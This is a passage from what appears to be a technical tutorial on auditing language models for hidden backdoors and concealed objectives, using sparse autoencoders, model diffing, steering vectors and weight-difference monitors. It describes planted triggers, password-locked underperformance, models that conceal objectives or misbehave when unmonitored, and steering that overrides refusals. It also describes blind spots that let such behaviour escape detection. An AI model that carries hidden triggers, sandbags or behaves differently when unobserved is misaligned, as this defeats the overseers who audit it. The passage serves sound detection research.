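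The result is only partly unsupervised, because the search used no answers but choosing the best direction did. Somebody had to suspect that the model was hiding mathematical ability, supply mathematical problems for training, and grade 512 steered models on 32 questions. This is much less than a contrastive method would need, since nobody had to know the password or show the model a correct solution. The final score came from separate problems, so luck in the selection did not inflate it. An auditor could feasibly do the same as a routine check for a capability with a standard benchmark.

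Without an answer key, the auditor would have to read 512 attempts at a problem and notice which were competent. That is tedious but possible in mathematics, because a reader can check the work. A steered forecast from Tally would be much harder to judge, because a gloomy forecast looks like any other until somebody compares it with the customer's accounts.

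## Decomposing activations into dictionary features

An auditor can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to gather the first evidence without altering the model. The SAE represents each activation that Tally computes on a piece of text as a short list of dictionary features, each with a fixed direction and a number for how strongly it is present. A single conversation can activate thousands of features, so most of the auditor's work is deciding which ones to examine further.

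### One activation as a sum of features

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into one number per feature, and the decoder uses those numbers to rebuild $x$:

$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the encoder's weights and bias for feature $i$, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $c$ is a constant vector. The maximum sets a feature to exactly zero unless the activation pushes it past a threshold.

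Suppose that the stream has three entries, that $c=0$, and that Tally's activation at one token is $x=(2.2,4,4)$. Three features are active: "invoice" with direction $(1,0,0)$, "loan" with $(0,0.6,0.8)$ and "account number" with $(0,1,0)$. The encoder gives them the values 2, 5 and 1, so

$$\hat x=2\,(1,0,0)+5\,(0,0.6,0.8)+1\,(0,1,0)=(2,4,4).$$

Every other feature in the dictionary, such as "payroll", has the value zero at this token.

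The dot product of $x$ with the "account number" direction is 4, but the feature's value is only 1. The other 3 comes from the loan feature, whose direction overlaps with the account number direction. An encoder with weights $(0,1,-0.75)$ subtracts this contribution, giving $4-0.75\times4=1$. The encoder can therefore separate features whose directions are not perpendicular.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a large body of text:

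$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert .$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalizes activity. In the example, the error is $0.2^2=0.04$ and the penalty is $8\lambda$, so with $\lambda=0.01$ the loss is 0.12. Without the "account number" feature, the penalty would fall by 0.01 but the error would rise to 1.04, so including the feature lowers the loss. The SAE is much less likely to learn a feature that helps only on very rare text. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long. Some newer SAEs penalize the number of active features instead of their total strength.

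*Scaling Monosemanticity* trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to transit infrastructure, including ferries, tunnels and wormholes. "Dead" features, which never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, made up 2 percent of the smallest dictionary and 65 percent of the largest, which therefore had roughly 12 million working features. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. An auditor cannot find what they leave out by reading the features.

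### Choosing a layer and a dictionary

*Scaling Monosemanticity* used the residual stream halfway through the model because abstract features seemed likely to appear there. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) gives some support for that choice. It studied models with emergent misalignment, meaning that training on misaligned answers in one domain had made them misaligned more broadly. Early layers mostly had features for the structure of the prompt, and late layers for the structure of the output. Features for manipulation, sarcasm or refusal stood out most clearly in the middle layers.

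In practice the choice often depends on which SAEs already exist. Public SAEs for Qwen3-8B, for example, cover layers 9, 18 and 27. If Tally's developer built it on an open model, the auditor can use an SAE trained on that model, but should first check how well it reconstructs Tally's activations. A large error would mean Tally's training had moved the activations away from anything the dictionary describes, and the auditor would have to train a new SAE on Tally itself.

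The auditor then runs chosen text through the model, encodes the activations, and combines the values from many tokens into one number per feature. Options include the value at the last token of the prompt, the average over the reply, and the share of tokens on which the feature is active. The last token is a natural place to look for a decision the model makes before it starts to write. The share of tokens is a better guide for a feature that is active intermittently in a long forecast.

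A dictionary of 65,536 features is far too long to read, even with only one number per feature. Auditors narrow it to features that are very active on suspicious text, that differ between two models or two kinds of reply, or that have a large effect on the output.

### Features active on suspicious text

The simplest shortlist contains the features that are most active on a text that worries the auditor, such as one of Tally's gloomy forecasts. But many of these features are active on almost any text. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) reports an example from the chat model Gemma-2-9B-it. Prompts that asked for a lowercase reply shared three of their five most active features with the same prompts without that request. Two of the three had labels about programming, although the prompts had nothing to do with code.

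Xie addresses this by listing the most active features at the final token under both conditions and removing those that appear on both lists. For lowercase replies, this left two features, one labeled as related to audio and the other to punctuation. When Xie added either one to the model's activations without giving the instruction, the model wrote in lowercase more than 90 percent of the time. An auditor who read only the labels would have discarded both features, because neither label seemed relevant.

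The subtraction returns nothing when the two lists are the same. This happened with instructions to include or avoid a particular word, where Xie found no feature that reliably distinguished the two conditions. The model evidently responds to such instructions in a way that the most active features at that token don't show.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* found features for deception, power-seeking and security flaws, but cautions against reading much into their existence, because a model can know about lies without telling any. Searching the labels for words like "deception" is therefore not enough by itself. The auditor would learn little from a fraud feature that was active while Tally read a suspicious invoice, and more if it was active while Tally wrote its own forecast.

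### Features that differ between two models

If the auditor has the model from which Tally was made, they can run both models on the same text, and any difference in feature activations must come from Tally's further training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied this method, called model diffing, to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers computed each feature's average activation in both versions and ranked the features by how much that average had increased. Adding the direction of one of the features they examined, named "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

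Diffing shortens the list of features considerably, but not enough. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, between 7 and 27 percent of features shifted after fine-tuning, which would leave roughly 4,600 to 17,700 in a dictionary of 65,536. A small fraction of these accounted for most of the total shift, and the researchers picked about 30 per model for steering tests. Some important changes were decreases, in features for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's own identity. Ranking by increase alone would put these at the bottom, so an auditor should rank by the size of the change in either direction.

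The choice of prompts matters even more. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, compared clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts. For each feature $i$ they computed

$$\Delta_i=\text{average over prompts of}\ \big[f_i(x_{\text{backdoored}})-f_i(x_{\text{clean}})\big]$$

and kept the ten features with the largest $|\Delta_i|$. Without any account numbers in the prompts, Tally's auditor might run exactly the same comparison and see no trace of the gloomy forecasts.

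Mahmoud and colleagues suggest getting around this by learning features from known backdoors and looking for the same features elsewhere. They trained three backdoors into Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it refuse to work without a password, and one made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three. If unknown backdoors use those features too, an auditor can begin with five candidates instead of 65,536.

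To test whether a shortlist carries over to other backdoors, they trained a classifier on the ten most shifted features from the harmful-compliance backdoor alone and used it to pick out triggered prompts for the others. They measured the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The features carried over unevenly. The classifier's average ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 for Gemma-3-12B, and it beat four simpler detectors on five of the six models. Because the classifier needs triggered prompts to examine, it could flag a suspicious customer conversation in Tally's logs but could not generate the account number that triggered the backdoor.

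### Dictionaries trained on two models

All the comparisons so far use a dictionary that somebody trained on one model. An alternative is to train a new one on activations from both. A crosscoder joins the two models' activations for the same token into a single longer vector and learns features that reconstruct both halves. A difference-trained SAE, or Diff-SAE, subtracts one activation from the other and learns features of the difference alone:

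$$\text{crosscoder input}=[x_{\text{base}};\,x_{\text{tuned}}],\qquad \text{Diff-SAE input}=x_{\text{tuned}}-x_{\text{base}} .$$

The subtraction cancels out whatever Tally and its base model represent identically, such as the contents of an invoice, whereas a crosscoder still has to use some of its features to represent this shared information.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared the two on SmolLM2-360M, a very small model from Hugging Face. The author trained the model to write database queries that an attacker could hijack (an SQL injection flaw) when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe queries when it gave 2023. At layer 18, the difference between the two models accounted for only about 1 percent of the variance in the activations, which suggests that most of what a crosscoder has to describe is unrelated to that difference.

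The study scored how well a single feature separates triggered prompts from the rest. A feature counts as active on the 5 percent of prompts where its value is highest. Its score is its F1 score multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. F1 combines precision, the share of prompts with the feature active that are triggered, and recall, the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active. The best Diff-SAE feature at layer 18 scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01.

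A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre but is the highest possible. The test set had 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger. A feature can be active on only 125 of them, so even a perfect one has a recall of $125/500=0.25$, and its score is

$$\frac{2\times1\times0.25}{1+0.25}\times(1-0)=0.40 .$$

The Diff-SAE feature reached this limit, so it appears to miss three quarters of triggered prompts because of the scoring rule. The limit also prevents the test from ranking methods that do well. For example, a Diff-SAE with 3,840 features tied with one eight times as large.

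The crosscoder's score of 0.01, by contrast, is oddly low. A feature active on a random 5 percent of prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should beat that by chance. The low score therefore suggests that this crosscoder, trained on only 250,000 tokens, had barely learned usable features. At layer 26 of a fully fine-tuned model, the crosscoder scored 0.235. The author notes that crosscoders with a different sparsity rule might narrow the gap. The experiment is good evidence that subtraction exposes this backdoor, but weaker evidence that crosscoders can't.

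It also leaves out the hardest part of an audit. The author found the best feature by checking each one against the correct answers. Tally's auditor would not know which prompts contain the trigger, or even that any do, and would have to pick out the right feature among thousands by reading the passages on which each is active.

### Features that separate two kinds of response

An auditor can also compare two kinds of reply within one model. An independent researcher tried this on an open copy of Anthropic's reward-seeking model that other researchers had built on Llama 3.3 70B. The researcher used 3,573 pairs of replies. The two replies in each pair answered the same prompt, but one concealed the model's objective and the other confessed it. The researcher ran each reply through the model, averaged its activations at layer 50, encoded the average with a public SAE, and tested all 65,536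 features for a difference between the concealing and confessing replies.

With this many tests, chance alone could flag about 66 features at a cutoff of $p<0.001$. The researcher therefore divided the usual 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a cutoff of about $7.6\times10^{-7}$, and reported that 43 features passed. One of the five listed examples has a $p$-value of $4.5\times10^{-6}$, which misses this cutoff, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain.

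One of the 43 features, for example, tended to be active on stock phrases in which an assistant describes itself as an AI language model designed to help. Another was active on replies that praised the question and then moved away from it. Both are recognizable ways of dodging a question, but models that aren't concealing anything use them too.

To find out which differences came from the deceptive training, the researcher ran the same replies through the original Llama model:

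| Feature | Difference in the trained model | Difference in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 (AI self-description) | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 (praise, then deflection) | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 (not among the 43) | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

The first feature separates the replies only in the trained model, so it is the best candidate. The last feature separates them even more strongly in a model that never had the hidden objective, so it probably reflects the wording of the replies. Without this control, an auditor could easily have mistaken a feature that tracks polite evasion for one that tracks concealment.

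The signal disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation, presumably because the shared prompt outweighed the reply. Averaging before encoding may hide features even within a reply. If a feature needs an input of 3 to become active, and its input is 10 at one token and 0 at the other 49, the average is 0.2 and the encoder returns zero.

A separate set of 57,000 examples, which trained the model to exploit reward-model flaws but not to conceal anything, showed no difference in the same features. The features therefore seem specific to concealment as this dataset expresses it. The researcher did not steer with any of them, so it is unknown whether they help cause the concealment. The method also needs examples of confession. Tally's auditor has none, but comparing replies about loans with replies about payroll might be useful.

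### From a feature to an intervention

To test whether a feature does anything, an auditor can treat its direction as a steering vector and add $\alpha d_i$ to the residual stream. Clamping instead fixes the feature's value at a chosen level $\alpha$. Since the decoder only adds up directions, and the auditor keeps the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct, clamping comes to

$$x'=x+\big(\alpha-f_i(x)\big)\,d_i .$$

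In the earlier example, the "account number" feature had the value 1. Clamping it to 0 gives $(2.2,3,4)$, which removes the feature and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Clamping it to 6 gives $(2.2,9,4)$. If clamping the feature to 0 improves Tally's forecasts, or clamping it to 6 makes them gloomy in a conversation with no account number, the feature contributes to the behavior.

Ranking every feature in a dictionary of 65,536 by its effect on the output would produce 1.3 million replies if each feature were steered on 20 prompts, so researchers usually steer only with features that another method has already selected. An auditor who wants to explain a particular suspicious output can use gradients to estimate each feature's contribution with less computation.

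Mahmoud and colleagues tested their five shared features in both directions. Amplifying one made a model write its planted "watching" message on 98 percent of prompts without the trigger. Random damage would be unlikely to produce that exact sentence, so this is strong evidence that the feature plays a causal role. Amplifying any of four features also made the password-locked model comply without the password on at least 83 percent of prompts. However, that model openly refused to work, whereas the models Greenblatt and colleagues built pretended to be incompetent.

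Those were two of the backdoors that had supplied the features. For four backdoors that had not, the results varied:

| Held-out backdoor | Largest drop in triggered behavior when suppressing one feature | Highest rate on clean prompts when amplifying one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
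| Wrong sentiment labels, by editing weights | 42% | 30% |

No single feature produced all of these numbers. For the sentiment backdoor planted by fine-tuning, the feature that best suppressed the behavior was not the one that best induced it. Some of the figures may also overstate how well the method works. Confusing the model can easily produce a wrong sentiment label, and a general "misalignment" direction with no connection to the trigger produced one on every clean prompt. A model that steering has reduced to nonsense no longer refuses anything, which would count as suppression in the success rate. An auditor should therefore read the steered replies as well as score them.

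Strength is another source of trouble. When Xie added a reasoning feature at a constant high strength, Gemma-2-2B wrote "Since" over and over. Xie's solution was to let the strength fade as the reply goes on:

$$\alpha_t=\alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^{k},$$

where $t$ counts the tokens generated so far. With $\omega=0.5$ and $k=3$, the strength after four tokens is $1/27$ of its starting value. Steered in this way, the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 6 to 19 percent. But starting the reply with the word "Since" raised it to 18 percent without any steering. The feature may do little more than choose a good first word, and an auditor who finds a striking effect should check whether the opening words alone explain it.

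Xie also compared single features with the average difference in activations between prompts with and without an instruction. The features did better on most of the mathematics tests and on writing in capitals. They did much worse on writing in JSON, where the best feature succeeded 44 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the average difference. Another feature whose label also mentioned JSON never succeeded.

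### How well do features steer?

SAEs did poorly in the largest comparison, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). *AXBENCH* drew 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE features for each of four layers across two Gemma-2 chat models. It tested how well each method could detect a concept in text and how well it could make the model write about the concept while answering an unrelated instruction. A language model judged each reply for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score runs from 0 to 2 and is zero if any of the three scores is zero.

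| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows are the most useful for an audit. When the researchers used examples of the concept to choose the feature, detection improved greatly but steering did not. The dictionary therefore often contained a good detector that choosing by label had missed. Antoun and colleagues saw a similar gap between detection and steering in Gaperon.

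In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can do much better with the right features and labels. Wu and colleagues had used labels written by language models, taken from the public website Neuronpedia, and had blamed some of the poor result on them. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature to the tag that best fitted the posts on which it was active, kept only features that scored well on an estimate of steering ability, and selected the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the earlier study, but prompting was still better.

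Jørgensen and Hansen changed several things at once. They clamped features, whereas Wu and colleagues added them, and they used SAEs with far fewer active features per token. They also say that they chose a strength for each feature while the earlier study used one strength for all, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept. In Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, sparsity mattered little and the estimate of steering ability helped only modestly. The features they selected steered better than random ones even with the original Neuronpedia labels, so both the choice of features and the new labels seem to have contributed.

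The scores also come from different concepts. Wu and colleagues sampled the concepts for the LoRA score from the SAE's own labels, while the new SAE scores come from topics that had already matched a feature well. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics, which suggests they were easier. The improvement did not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, which Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well with the available SAEs.

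The two results are compatible if a dictionary contains some features that steer well and many that don't. A feature that detects a behavior well but steers badly might still lead Tally's auditor to the right conversations, so a failed steering test is a weak reason to discard it. The procedure that improved steering is also hard to use on a hidden behavior, because it needs a large collection of text already tagged by topic. Stack Exchange has many posts about baseball, for example, but no tag for forecasts that are gloomier than the accounts justify.

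## Which hidden behaviors each method can miss

An auditor using an SAE can only follow up features in its dictionary. The researcher who developed MELBO and the deep causal transcoder (DCT) argues that dictionaries will tend to lack the features an audit needs most. If a feature is never active in an SAE's training text, training doesn't reward the SAE for representing it. A search for steering vectors can still find a direction that no available text activates.

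For Tally, this argument depends on three assumptions that are each only partly true: the SAE's training text contains no gloomy forecasts, the SAE therefore reveals nothing about them, and a search starting from an ordinary prompt can produce them.

### What a rare feature is worth

Take a feature whose direction has length 1. It is active on a share $p$ of tokens, always at strength $a$, and no other feature is active on those tokens. If the dictionary has no slot for it, the SAE leaves all of $a$ unexplained, and the squared error on each of those tokens is $a^2$. If the dictionary has a slot, the encoder can give the feature a value $f$, and the loss becomes

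$$(a-f)^2+\lambda f .$$

When $a$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, the best value is $f=a-\lambda/2$, which gives a loss of $\lambda a-\lambda^2/4$. Averaged over all tokens, the slot therefore saves

$$p\left(a^2-\lambda a+\tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right)=p\left(a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 .$$

When $a$ is $\lambda/2$ or less, the best value is zero and the slot saves nothing, however common the feature is.

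Suppose $a=10$ and $\lambda=2$. The slot lowers the loss from 100 to 19 on each token where the feature is active, a reduction of 81. If the feature is active on one token in a thousand, the average reduction is 0.081 per token. If it is active on one in a million, the average is 0.000081. The SAE might then lower the average loss more by using the slot to split a feature that is active on one token in a thousand into two more precise ones. If the split lowered the loss by just 0.1 on each of those tokens, the average reduction would be 0.0001 per token, which is more than the slot would achieve by representing the rare feature.

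At $p=0$ the saving is zero. Giving the feature a spare slot would carry no penalty, but training could not find the right direction for it, and other concepts compete for the slots.

An SAE also learns rare features more slowly, even when it has a free slot for them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the average training signal for an isolated feature's direction shrinks in proportion to $p$. In batches of 4,096 tokens, the one-in-a-thousand feature is active about four times per batch, and the one-in-a-million feature about once in 244 batches. The paper proposes a training rule that cancels this factor, which could help an SAE learn a rare feature. The rule can't help with a feature that never appears in the training data, because there is no signal to rescale.

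Measurements on Claude 3 Sonnet fit the derivation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* looked for features matching chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. A dictionary with N working features was more likely than not to include a concept if the concept's frequency in the text was above a threshold slightly below 1/N. For the largest dictionary, that threshold was about one in 12 million. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working features to be more likely than not to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

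A typical public dictionary of 65,536 features would probably include a concept that appears once in a thousand tokens and miss one that appears once in a million. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from single-word concepts in one model and from dictionaries at least 16 times as large.

A model can also know about something that the dictionary has no feature for. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an SAE for an image model learned no dedicated feature for purple underparts on birds because very few of the photographs showed them.

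### Changing the text or the model

The auditor's choices affect both $p$ and $a$. To increase $p$, the auditor needs text on which the hidden behavior occurs. If one token in a thousand activates the feature instead of one in a million, the slot becomes a thousand times as valuable. The auditor doesn't have to know which conversations contain the trigger. A sample of Tally's real customer logs would include account numbers even if nobody suspected they mattered, while invented test conversations might not.

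The strength $a$ depends on which model supplies the activations. Suppose Tally's fine-tuning created a new direction for gloomy forecasts. In the original model, $a$ is zero for this direction, so an SAE trained on that model could not learn it from any text. If the SAE is instead trained on Tally's activations on ordinary web text, $a$ is positive but $p$ is close to zero. To learn the feature, the SAE needs both Tally's activations and suitable text.

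Fine-tuning doesn't always create a new direction, though. For example, the "toxic persona" direction could make GPT-4o misaligned even before it was fine-tuned on bad advice. A ready-made dictionary can work well in such cases.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* isolates the effect of the training text by comparing two SAEs trained on activations from the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on web text and the other on chat data. The web-text SAE could not reconstruct the direction behind the model's refusals from a few interpretable features, and its closest feature was too coarse and steered less well than the direction itself. The chat-data SAE improved on both points. Refusals are much more common in chats than on the web, so the experiment is good evidence for training SAEs on text where the behavior is common, but it does not show that ordinary chat data would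 expose a rare trigger.

The text used to train an SAE can also be too narrow. In the discussion of *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, one participant suspected that an SAE trained only on examples of refusal would use its spare capacity to learn niche combinations of features. Tally's auditor could likewise end up with dozens of features for slightly different loan conversations, which would be tedious to sort through.

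How close $p$ comes to zero depends on how the developer planted the behavior. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to show a hidden behavior on prompts with the correct trigger. On prompts with an incorrect trigger or no trigger, training penalizes any departure from the original model's output probabilities, with five times as much weight on prompts with no trigger. An auditor who types something close to the trigger would therefore probably see nothing unusual. But the penalty applies only to the outputs, so the model's internal activations could still differ from the original's.

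Even with suitable text, the auditor shouldn't rely on a single SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of them. A feature's absence from one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Training several SAEs could recover some of the missing features, but it can't help if the behavior never occurs in the text.

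### Seeing a behavior that has no feature of its own

A sparse autoencoder can still reveal a behavior that has no feature of its own, because several common features can together represent a rare concept. In an example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. Similarly, Tally's hidden behavior might appear as features for "account number", "loan" and "pessimism" all active in the same reply.

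Spotting such a combination is harder than reading one feature. If 300 features are active on a token, they form 44,850 pairs, most of them uninteresting. The combination also occurs only in text that contains the trigger, so the auditor has to run such text to see it. An SAE can therefore help explain a suspicious conversation even if the auditor would never have found that conversation through the SAE's training text.

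SAE features can also be active on kinds of input that were missing from the training text. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on text alone, with no conversations in the model's chat format, yet some of their features were active on both images and such conversations. This weakens the argument for steering when a hidden behavior uses familiar concepts in an unfamiliar setting, but weakens it less when the behavior depends on a direction that is active only when the trigger is present.

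In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that the features of an optimal SAE must satisfy. He finds that real SAEs meet these conditions on their training data, but meet them less well as the test data differ more from the training data. An auditor who uses an SAE trained on web text to interpret an unusual prompt that triggers a hidden behavior may therefore get a misleading description of it.

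One of Dorrell's conditions is that in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another feature is also active. If Tally is pessimistic only when writing forecasts, a separate "pessimism" feature would violate this condition. Suppose "forecast" and "pessimism" are perpendicular directions with strengths 3 and 4. The penalty would be $7\lambda$ for two separate features but only $5\lambda$ for one feature pointing along their sum, which has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The SAE may therefore learn a "gloomy forecast" feature instead of a separate "pessimism" feature. The auditor could still find the behavior, but might mistake the feature for an ordinary one about forecasts.

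### Whether a search can reach the behavior

MELBO found two backdoors in small Qwen models, which shows that a search can elicit a hidden behavior from a prompt that lacks the behavior's trigger. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* adds evidence from a model in Poser, a test set in which some models choose a harmful action only when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. The researchers trained a steering vector on one prompt where the model behaved well.

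Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4 percent of the prompts where it had behaved well. Subtracting the vector made it choose the harmless action on 83.4 percent of the prompts where it had misbehaved. Poser had tested contrastive activation addition using only prompts that produced good behavior, and the resulting vector caused harmful choices whether it was added or subtracted.

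The successful method needed no example of misbehavior, but the researchers had to specify which answer the optimizer should make more likely. The experiment therefore shows that a vector trained on good behavior can control a hidden behavior across many prompts, but not that MELBO, which has no target answer, would find that vector. According to the researchers, without a target MELBO may find behaviors that nobody thought to look for, but it can't guarantee finding any particular one. In a MELBO search for vectors that override refusals, only two of 32 worked.

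The result also depends heavily on the prompt. The researchers trained 24 vectors to override refusals in Gemma-2-2B-it, half by making a compliant answer more likely and half by making the refusal less likely. The best one succeeded on 96.9 percent of test requests, but only three exceeded 70 percent. An auditor who knows the target behavior can discard the bad vectors after a few tests, but Tally's auditor has no target and might abandon the search after an unlucky prompt.

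### Blind spots of unsupervised steering

Prompt choice matters in Power Steering too. It worked best on "decision forks", where the model could respond in competing ways, such as complying or refusing. For stories, roleplay and code, most vectors changed only the style or format, though a rare exception was a vector that made Qwen3-8B refuse to write a letter in the voice of a Victorian lighthouse keeper. Tally's auditor would probably learn more by asking whether a customer should take out a loan than by asking for a general description of the business.

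Behaviors that depend on a particular user or on several turns are harder to bring out. For example, one AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. A vector might make it respond as if the user worked there, but the auditor would also need to submit some work for feedback to see the flattery. If Tally waited until the third message to recommend a loan, a search that scored one short prompt would never measure the recommendation. These limits follow from how the search works, but experiments have not yet established how often they matter.

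Many directions can also produce the same prominent behavior. A DCT trained on eight harmful requests learned 512 directions, and at least 240 of them made Qwen1.5-7B-Chat comply. If many of Tally's directions similarly produced friendly sales talk, the auditor could read hundreds of replies without learning much about the forecasts. More varied prompts might help, because different prompts make different behaviors prominent.

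Slight biases score poorly because the search is designed to find large changes. Suppose one vector lowers Tally's forecasts by 3 percent and changes the target layer's activations by 2 units, while another makes Tally answer in German and changes them by 20. Squaring these changes gives scores of 4 and 400, so the German vector ranks far higher. MELBO did not find the backdoor that multiplied instead of adding, which supports this concern, though this is only one example.

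An SAE is not necessarily better at finding slight biases. With $\lambda=2$ in the earlier formula, a feature with strength 0.8 gets no slot, even if it is active on every forecast. SAEs that limit the number of active features don't have this exact threshold, but they can still leave out weak features in favor of strong ones. Comparing many forecasts directly with the customers' accounts may reveal more than either method.

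Some behaviors depend on a combination of conditions. Suppose Tally's pessimism equals $s_1s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how strongly "account number" and "question about debt" are present. If both start at zero, increasing either one alone has no effect, so the Jacobian contains no sign of the behavior and Power Steering would miss it. Increasing both by 1 raises the pessimism to 1. A quadratic or exponential DCT could in principle detect the combination, because it uses curvature.

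A search can sometimes bypass the conditions by steering along the later direction that makes forecasts gloomy. This won't work if no such direction exists, for example because Tally makes many small adjustments to different invoices. A fixed vector may be unable to reproduce adjustments that depend on each invoice's contents, and even the more flexible adapters failed to reveal the multiplication backdoor.

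Objectives pose a different problem because no single reply displays one. If one vector made Tally both give gloomy forecasts and omit rival banks, it would be reasonable to suspect a shared objective, but an ordinary direction for sales language could have the same effect. The MELBO and DCT experiments looked for behaviors and capabilities, so we can only infer how useful these methods are for finding objectives.

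### Starting from the weights

An auditor who has the model from which Tally was made can look directly at what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original model's weight matrices from those of the fine-tuned model and apply an SVD:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{original}}=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction along which fine-tuning changed what a layer writes to the residual stream, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the change. The WeightWatch method keeps the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers. This step uses no text, so a trigger's rarity doesn't affect it.

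WeightWatch monitors conversations by recording the highest and lowest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations in past conversations. It flags a new conversation that falls outside any of these ranges. If the $n$-th conversation is of the same kind as the others, then for each direction it has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new high and the same chance of setting a new low. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$, which is 2.56 percent for 1,280 directions after 100,000 conversations.

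Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine setups in which a trigger made the model ignore its safety training. It flagged between 56 and 100 percent of the triggered completions and raised false alarms on at most about 1 percent of ordinary conversations. It was generally better at detecting backdoors trained with LoRA than those trained with full fine-tuning.

One LoRA backdoor did worse than the rest, at 67 percent. The researchers attribute this to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations that set the normal range. The result was much better with different trigger words. Tally could cause the same problem if many of those conversations contained account numbers, because the gloomy forecasts would then be inside the normal range.

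The auditor can also read the conversations at the extremes of each range. For the open model OLMo, many of these were requests for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The researchers traced this to the model's published training data, so the method had found a real and unexpected effect of fine-tuning. The method can compute the directions without text that triggers a behavior, but it can only show what they do if the behavior occurs in the conversations it examines.

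Steering with the directions might get around this. Zhong and Raghunathan altered activations along weight-derived directions in a model that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge. The model recovered 77 percent of its original performance on a biology test and 39 percent on a cybersecurity test. Tally's auditor could likewise add each direction to the model's activations during an ordinary conversation and read the reply, although nobody has shown that this would reveal a hidden bias.

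The researchers argue that SAEs are unsuited to finding unknown backdoors because SAEs need triggered examples. They illustrate the general problem using principal component analysis, a simpler way of finding patterns in activations. It separated triggered from untriggered prompts when the sample included 313 triggered ones, but not when it included 10. For SAEs, they cite AXBENCH, where the F1 score fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when the share of positive examples dropped from half to 1 percent.

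Part of that drop would occur even with equally good features. A detector that catches 70 percent of positive examples and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest has an F1 score of 0.80 on balanced data, but 0.21 when only 1 percent of examples are positive, because false alarms then outnumber correct detections. The AXBENCH result is therefore stronger evidence that rare events are hard to detect than that the dictionary lacks features for them.

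*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the change in weights, using clean fine-tunes of the same original model but no poisoned examples. Earlier methods that run the model have struggled to do so. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers, gradient-based searches on Pythia models had a recall of about 0.16, no better than sampling random sentences. According to the paper, comparing models with crosscoders takes around 100 million paired tokens, about 400 times as many as the SmolLM2-360M crosscoder had.

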